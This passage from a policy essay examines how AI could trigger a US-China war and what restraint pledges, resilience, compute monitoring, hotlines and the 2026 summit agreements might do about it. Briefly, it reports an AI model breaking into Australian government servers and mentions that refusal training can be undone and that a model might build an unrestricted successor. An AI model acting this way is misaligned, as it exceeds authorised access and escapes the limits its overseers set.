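Peace may not depend on any of these inventions. In *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War*, a 2025 article for the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, RAND researchers Zachary Burdette, Karl Mueller, Jim Mitre and Lily Hoak examined six possible routes to war. AI could shift the balance of power and tempt the stronger state to attack, or frighten the weaker state into a preventive war. It could reduce the human and material losses from aggression. It could cause economic and social upheaval, and leaders might attack another country to divert attention from it. Military AI systems could act in ways nobody intended, and decision-support systems could give leaders incorrect or very hawkish advice.

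They conclude that none of these is likely to trigger a major war directly. Leaders usually try to manage crises instead of escalating them, nuclear weapons discourage aggression, and institutions, human oversight and crisis-management procedures provide further protection.

Nuclear deterrence is the best answer to the first three routes, because neither a stronger army nor cheaper drones would protect a country's cities from retaliation. It also makes war with another great power a very dangerous way to distract the public from unemployment. A leader who wanted a distraction could attack a much weaker country, or blame foreigners without attacking them. The habit of managing crises is more relevant to unintended actions, and the Cold War record suggests that it helps, although the two sides got through some crises partly by luck. Accurate AI would largely close only one route on the list,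 bad advice. But the advice would have to be accurate enough for a nuclear crisis, and nobody has a good way to test that.

The verdict covers only wars that AI triggers directly. Even if it is right, AI could make a war over Taiwan somewhat more likely, for instance by making one government less willing to back down. Some of the protections are also less secure than others. Nuclear deterrence would survive a good deal of neglect, but human oversight and crisis procedures last only as long as governments choose to keep them, and a government that fears falling behind may think they slow it down.

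## What governments can do to lower the risk

Governments can strengthen their existing safeguards for managing crises and add new ones, but no single measure would block every route to war. A hotline can correct a false alarm, but it doesn't help a government that has correctly concluded that its rival will soon be able to dominate it. That government needs a credible promise from its rival not to do so.

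### Promising restraint

A preventive war happens in Fearon's model because the rising state can't bind itself. Patell and Guest look for ways the United States could do so. Under the strategy they call restraint, it would keep developing AI but commit itself never to use it to threaten another country's survival. To make the commitment believable, it could accept four types of cost:

| Type of cost | When the state pays | Example |
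|---|---|---|
| Sunk | Now, whatever it does later | Setting up an inspection office |
| Instalment | Later, whatever it does | Running the office every year |
| Tied hands | Only if it breaks the promise | A ruined reputation |
| Reducible | Now, but it recovers the cost by keeping the promise | Assets that a third country holds |

A mathematical model shows why a country can't prove its restraint by incurring sunk costs. Suppose that each country would lose 20 in a war, that an aggressive America would gain 100 by dominating China, and that China will attack unless America first makes some large sacrifice. A restrained America has no use for domination, so it would sacrifice at most 20 to prevent the attack. An aggressive America would sacrifice up to 120, because it would avoid the war and could dominate China later. Since an aggressive America would make any sacrifice that a restrained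 one would, China can't tell from the sacrifice which one it faces.

A penalty for breaking the promise works better if it exceeds what an aggressive government would gain by breaking it. With a penalty of 30, an aggressive America would still come out 70 ahead by breaking its word. With a penalty above 100, even an aggressive America would do better to keep its word, so China would not need to know which kind of government it faced. But if AI raised the value of domination to 1,000, a penalty of 100 would be too small to deter an aggressive America.

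Patell and Guest suggest several steps that need no new technology. The president could appoint officials with a record of respecting other countries' sovereignty. The Pentagon could let more members of Congress see its most secret AI weapons programmes, and Congress could insist on being consulted before a first strike. Such a law would need careful wording. A 2014 bill covered only combat that involved members of the armed forces and lasted more than a week, so it might not have applied to a software attack that ended within hours. These rules would also help restrain leaders who gain personally from war, because more people would have a chance to object. But new rules for secret AI weapons could convince a rival that such weapons were coming.

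A stronger measure would be for American developers to build AI that refuses to help subjugate another country, even on the president's orders. Obedient AI makes the government's promises hard to believe, so the government would have to give up some of that obedience. Developers can't yet make systems refuse reliably, and anyone with a copy of the trained model can cheaply undo the training. The system might also help build a successor without the restriction, or invent something for civilian use that the army could turn into a weapon. China would need to check all of this and also be sure that there was no secret second system.

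The most ambitious proposals would make a broken promise expensive or physically difficult:

- **Escrow.** The United States could keep many of its AI chips in a country it doesn't control and use them remotely. If it attacked, that country could seize or destroy them. But a government strong enough to dominate China might also be able to take its chips back.
- **Active shields** are weapons that work only in defence, such as a missile that disables itself over a rival's territory. A missile can check its location fairly easily. Software that has to decide who started a war is much easier to fool, and each government would want rules it knew how to cheat.
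- **Automatic degradation** would shut down important assets, such as the power supply to military data centres, if sensors detected an American first strike. A false reading could then disarm a country that had done nothing wrong.

Patell and Guest find a partial precedent for automatic punishment in the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran, under which UN sanctions would return unless the Security Council voted to stop them. Britain, France and Germany used this procedure in 2025. Russia and China rejected the result, so even an automatic penalty depended on other governments to enforce it.

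The hardest case is a rival that is sure the United States will gain a decisive advantage and use it. Almost any penalty would then be too small. Patell and Guest think a believable commitment might still be possible if Washington combined many policies with technical breakthroughs, but they think the United States is very unlikely to agree to the most drastic mechanisms today.

A rival that is unsure whether it will be dominated would be easier to reassure. Suppose China would lose 100 if the United States dominated it and 20 from a war now. It should then attack only if it puts the chance of domination above 20 per cent. In the earlier example, a government gave even odds to each of three doubtful steps, which made the chance of domination one in eight. If China gave each step 70 per cent, the chance would be about 34 per cent, and it would attack. Measures that halved the chance of the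 last step, that Washington would use its advantage, would lower the total to about 17 per cent, so China would wait even though it still doubted American restraint.

Critics may reply that restraint rewards a rival for threatening war. Patell and Guest answer that the United States would benefit too, and that it sometimes chose stability over the ability to win a nuclear war when designing its Cold War forces. But they accept that a rival could use the same mechanisms to extract promises unrelated to its survival. A narrow promise is harder to exploit. The United States could give up the ability to overthrow the Chinese government without giving up the defence of Taiwan, although Beijing might not accept that distinction.

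### Making an attack on AI projects unattractive

Restraint gives a rival less reason to attack, but a government can also limit what an attack would achieve or increase the harm the attacker would suffer. In the Perry World House and RAND collection, Mueller describes three ways to avert attacks on AI projects: denial, punishment and reassurance.

**Denial** means making an attack unlikely to succeed. A government can hide its data centres, defend them, strengthen them or keep spare capacity elsewhere. It has to pay for all this in advance, and an attacker can look for whatever the government left unprotected. Denial also works poorly against attacks that involve very little expense or risk, since a hacker may try them even with a small chance of success.

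**Punishment** deters sabotage by threatening retaliation, which a government can do with forces it already has. The threat has to go beyond sabotaging the attacker's AI project in return, because a state that is losing the AI race might welcome the loss of both projects. The attacker also has to believe that retaliation is likely, which depends partly on whether the victim can identify it. Everyone would know who had bombed a data centre, but a corrupted training run might look like a fault. Suppose the attacker would gain 3 units of benefit from sabotage and suffer 10 units of harm from retaliation. It will hold back only if it sees more than a 30 per cent chance of retaliation. If the victim has a 50 per cent chance of identifying the attacker, and would then respond half the time, the chance of retaliation is only 25 per cent. If better investigation raised the chance of identification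 to 70 per cent, the chance of retaliation would rise to 35 per cent, enough to deter the attack without new weapons.

**Reassurance** makes peace more attractive. It could include joint research, shared technology and more openness, or even deliberately leaving some AI facilities exposed. Mueller thinks rewards work best when they continue only as long as the other side behaves well. He doubts reassurance will help much between the United States and China in the near term, because governments tend to notice whatever confirms their suspicions.

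These approaches can conflict. A country can't both protect its data centres completely and leave them exposed to reassure a rival, and technology it shares to calm a rival might help that rival attack. Mueller therefore favours steps that do some good without much harm, such as spare capacity and better ways to identify saboteurs. He also advises the leading country not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its army. This would cost almost nothing, but AI companies attract investors by making large predictions, and governments have little control over them.

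### Riding out the race

RAND's Rideout strategy builds on denial. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should put avoiding disaster first, whatever course AI takes. Washington would make its AI industry more resilient, develop ways to counter a rival's new AI weapons as they appeared, and try to keep as many long-term options open as possible. The strategy does not aim to win the AI race or slow it down. Frelinger and Mueller were inspired by the developments that steadied the nuclear rivalry during the Cold War.

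In Fearon's model, both parts of the strategy could prevent a war. The state that expected its chance of victory to fall from 0.5 to 0.1 attacked, but it did not attack if it expected a fall to only 0.45. A country that can counter its rival's new weapons has less to fear if the rival develops them first. Resilience also discourages the rival from attacking. In the earlier example, a raid that delayed a project by one period gained the attacker about 0.4. If spare data centres cut the raid's chance of success to one in four, the expected gain falls to 0.1, which is too little to justify a raid that costs 0.2.

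Protecting AI facilities from attack takes years. A rival that sees the work under way knows a raid would succeed now and probably fail later, which gives it a new reason to attack early. For a similar reason, supporters of sabotage as a deterrent want governments to leave their AI projects somewhat exposed. The danger is smaller if a country spreads out its facilities from the start, as ordinary companies often do, than if it suddenly moves its most advanced project into a mountain.

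Mazarr proposes a related strategy called Resilient Equilibrium. The United States and China would formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects, while each monitored the other's progress and continued its own. The centrepiece would be a broad resilience programme covering power grids, cybersecurity, disaster recovery and public training. He admits that there is too little trust for the promises alone to solve the problem, but resilience would be useful even if they failed. In July 2026 RAND also suggested that a country skilled at managing AI risks might gain an advantage in the wider competition, because damaging incidents are becoming more common.

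Resilience works best when power shifts slowly or unevenly. If one country could gain a decisive advantage within months, spare data centres would protect its lead but would not make the losing country any safer. Mazarr is confident in resilience partly because he expects gradual change.

### Why inspectors would struggle

An enforceable agreement to limit military AI could end an arms race more directly. But in the Perry World House and RAND collection, political scientists Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI falls into a "dead zone" for arms control. Like Katzke and Futerman, they think civilian and military AI look alike and that inspections close enough to tell them apart would expose secrets.

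An AI inspector might have to see algorithms, training data and records of how an army used the system, which could show an enemy how to defeat it. Nuclear inspections carry less of this risk because inspectors can visit a power plant and learn very little about the country's tanks or aircraft. Vaynman and Volpe therefore reject the common proposal for an AI version of the International Atomic Energy Agency.

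Inspections can also reveal targets. During the 1990s, American intelligence used UN weapons inspections in Iraq to eavesdrop on Saddam Hussein's security services, and reportedly used what it learned to choose targets for a bombing campaign in December 1998. If a country gave a rival a map of its data centres to reassure it that nothing was hidden, the rival could also use the map to choose what to bomb.

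Monitoring computing power would reveal less than examining the software. Suppose an agreement limited training runs to 10<sup>26</sup> calculations. A data centre with 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips, each doing 4 × 10<sup>14</sup> useful calculations a second, would reach the limit in about 29 days. It would need well over 100 megawatts of electricity, which is hard to hide. A secret site with 5,000 chips might need only about 7 megawatts, but it would take about 19 months to reach the limit.

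Monitors could therefore probably detect a fast, very large project, but they would have more trouble with a slow one, especially if better algorithms cut the necessary calculations to a third and the 19 months to about six. Counting chips also wouldn't show what a known data centre was using them for. Chips that enforce agreed limits themselves might help, but Patell and Guest cite an estimate that this technology could take several years to develop.

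### A cartel of states and companies

Vaynman and Volpe think governments should try to make military AI recognisable instead of limiting AI itself. They compare this with rockets. In the 1960s American and Soviet missiles looked much like the rockets that carried satellites. Armies later put their missiles in underground silos, while space agencies kept large liquid-fuelled rockets above ground. This made the two easy to tell apart, although neither did it for arms control.

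A small group of leading states and companies could form what Vaynman and Volpe call an AI cartel and set similar rules for AI. The rules might require military systems to carry a digital watermark, run on special chips or use networks cut off from civilian ones. They might also require the systems to keep records that let an auditor follow their decisions. Countries outside the cartel would have to adopt the rules to buy advanced military AI from its members. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, whose members coordinate their nuclear exports, already uses access to technology this way.

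AI companies might join a certification scheme for commercial reasons. Wood products with a sustainability certificate can sell for more, and AI companies might likewise earn more if governments bought only approved systems. American chemical companies accepted the Chemical Weapons Convention partly because exclusion from regulated markets could have cost them $600 million a year. Governments can also pay for some of the enforcement, as they do under the Kimberley Process, in which customs officers check diamonds to keep rebel groups from financing wars with them.

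A watermark shows that a marked system is military, but its absence doesn't show that a system is civilian, so a government planning a surprise could use an unmarked commercial model. Vaynman and Volpe propose adding regular audits, and they expect early rules to make later cheating harder, as Iran found when it tried to hide nuclear work after accepting inspections. But the audits would bring back part of the secrecy problem.

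They also say the cartel could work only if cheating brought limited gains and no member could keep a secret advantage for long. The earlier prisoner's dilemma shows why both conditions matter. Each state got 4 a year when both held back, 2 when both raced, and 5 if it cheated while the other held back. If a state values next year's gains at 0.9 of this year's, and the other side races permanently once it finds out, cheating leaves the state better off only if it stays hidden for more than ten years. If AI raised the gain from cheating so that the cheating state got 15 a year, two years in secret would be enough.

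Vaynman and Volpe assume that the great powers will reach major AI milestones at about the same time and that no state will gain a huge advantage by getting there first. The cartel they propose might therefore slow an ordinary arms race, in which each country adds AI to its drones and ships. It would help much less if both governments thought the winner would dominate the loser, because the reward for cheating would be enormous.

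### Slowing a crisis down

Measures against accidents and false reports require less of governments, because neither side gains from a war that starts by mistake. During the Cuban missile crisis, one letter from Khrushchev took about half a day to reach Kennedy. The United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line the next year. In the imagined clash near Taiwan, a similar line between naval commanders could let Chinese officers ask, before shooting back, whether the American weapon had fired by accident.

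Advance notice of a rocket launch helps only if it reaches the radar crews. In January 1995 Norway launched a research rocket that it had told Russia about weeks earlier. The message never reached the Russian radar crews, who reported a possible American missile, and President Boris Yeltsin's aides brought him his nuclear briefcase. Russian leaders decided within minutes that there was no attack.

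AI creates new kinds of incidents that governments might need to explain to each other. In The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026), Cory Alpert describes news that an OpenAI model had broken into Australian government servers, and warns that AI could take hostile actions without any political decision. Australia is an American ally, but a Chinese ministry that found an American model in its network might take it for a government attack unless Washington quickly explained what had happened. Because a government could also call a deliberate attack an accident, its rival would want evidence to support the explanation.

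**Checking intelligence.** Governments can make rules about AI-assisted reports without negotiating with anyone. They could require analysts to state which claims came from a chatbot and attach the original documents. They could also require officers to get confirmation from a separate source before boarding a great power's ship. As with missile warnings, an independent second source could raise the chance that an alarm is right from 1 per cent to about 50 per cent, and a third could raise it to about 99 per cent. The extra checks would take time and let a few real shipments through, but that is usually better than boarding 100 innocent ships for every guilty one.

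**Longer decision times.** Two navies could also program their systems not to fire again for a set period without a commander's approval. In the earlier example of a limited war, an exchange of fire every 15 minutes for a day brought the risk of a major war to 62 per cent. A two-hour pause between exchanges would cut it to about 11 per cent. But neither navy could check the other's software, and a navy that paused while the other kept firing might lose ships. The pause is most practical at the start of a clash, when a navy that waits still has most of its fleet.

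Nuclear powers can give each other's leaders more time to decide by choosing where to put their weapons. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to destroy their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, including American missiles in West Germany that could reach Soviet territory in roughly ten minutes. Inspectors watched the destruction, and both countries complied at first. The United States later accused Russia of building a banned missile, and the treaty ended in 2019. A government can also give its own leader more time by making its submarines harder to find, which doesn't depend on another country keeping to a treaty.

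### What the United States and China have agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed AI when they met in Beijing in May 2026 and in Washington that September. The September meeting produced "personal diplomacy rather than big public breakthroughs", according to Holland and Brunnstrom (2026), in *Trump, Xi end summit with tea, tour of US archives*. ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) notes that it left the disputes over Taiwan and technology unresolved. But it did produce some agreements on communication:

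| What the governments agreed in September | What remained unclear |
|---|---|
| A regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next talks due in November | Whether it would lead to any limits on AI |
| A channel for reporting AI incidents | What counts as an incident, who would staff the channel and what would follow an alert |
| Faster work on military crisis communications | What new arrangements it would produce |

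*U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the incident channel has drawn comparisons with the Cold War hotline. *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (CBS News, 2026) reports that the two governments also agreed to speed up work on military communications. The White House said both sides would call AI "super intelligence", Trump's preferred term, but the Chinese government's version still calls it AI, according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), which quotes both versions. This difference is harmless, but the two governments will need to agree on harder definitions before the channel is much use.

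By mid-November, the United States and China were still working on a direct alert channel. EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) reports that the channel would cover serious incidents involving each country's own AI models, and that the two governments also planned to share methods for testing advanced models. Five days later, EconoTimes could find no public explanation of who would answer an alert (*U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

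A channel of this kind would help if an American model broke into a Chinese network and Washington knew about it. It would have helped little with the false report about the Chinese ship, because the officers planning to board it didn't know their intelligence was wrong. The work on military communications is probably more relevant to that sort of crisis, since Chinese officials could have used a working line to ask why American aircraft were approaching.

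A hotline between leaders also helps only if someone answers. After American bombs hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, President Clinton tried to telephone China's leader, Jiang Zemin, who didn't take his call for about a week. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined to speak to his American counterpart. A leader may refuse because he is angry, because he hasn't decided what to say, or because he thinks a reassuring conversation would let the other side off too lightly. Leaders are most likely to refuse for these reasons during a crisis, when the hotline is most important.

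Kelly, Mishra and Murphy (2026), American specialists at the Institute for Security and Technology, argue in *Before the first AI crisis* that Washington and Beijing need to talk regularly before an emergency. Officials who already know each other may find it easier to pass on an awkward question than two presidents would. The institute also promotes CATALINK, a proposed communications system meant to keep working during a conflict.

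Chinese views of the talks vary. After the May summit, an analysis from Fudan University (2026) called the long-term prospects for cooperation on AI promising and said the meeting had made dialogue on the subject more practical. But according to Asia Times (2026), Chinese state media and commentators expected further American controls and said Washington had asked for AI talks because it feared China was gaining the upper hand. The new chip rule in November is unlikely to have changed their minds.

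The British prime minister's office announced on 30 November 2026 that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20 to seek a wider agreement on AI, a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. This is still only a proposal, and it would need support from Washington and Beijing to have much effect on the risk of war between them. Disclosure could prevent some false alarms, and stronger oversight might stop a navy from letting software decide when to fire. But human oversight would not address the risk of a preventive war, because people would already be making the decision to start one.
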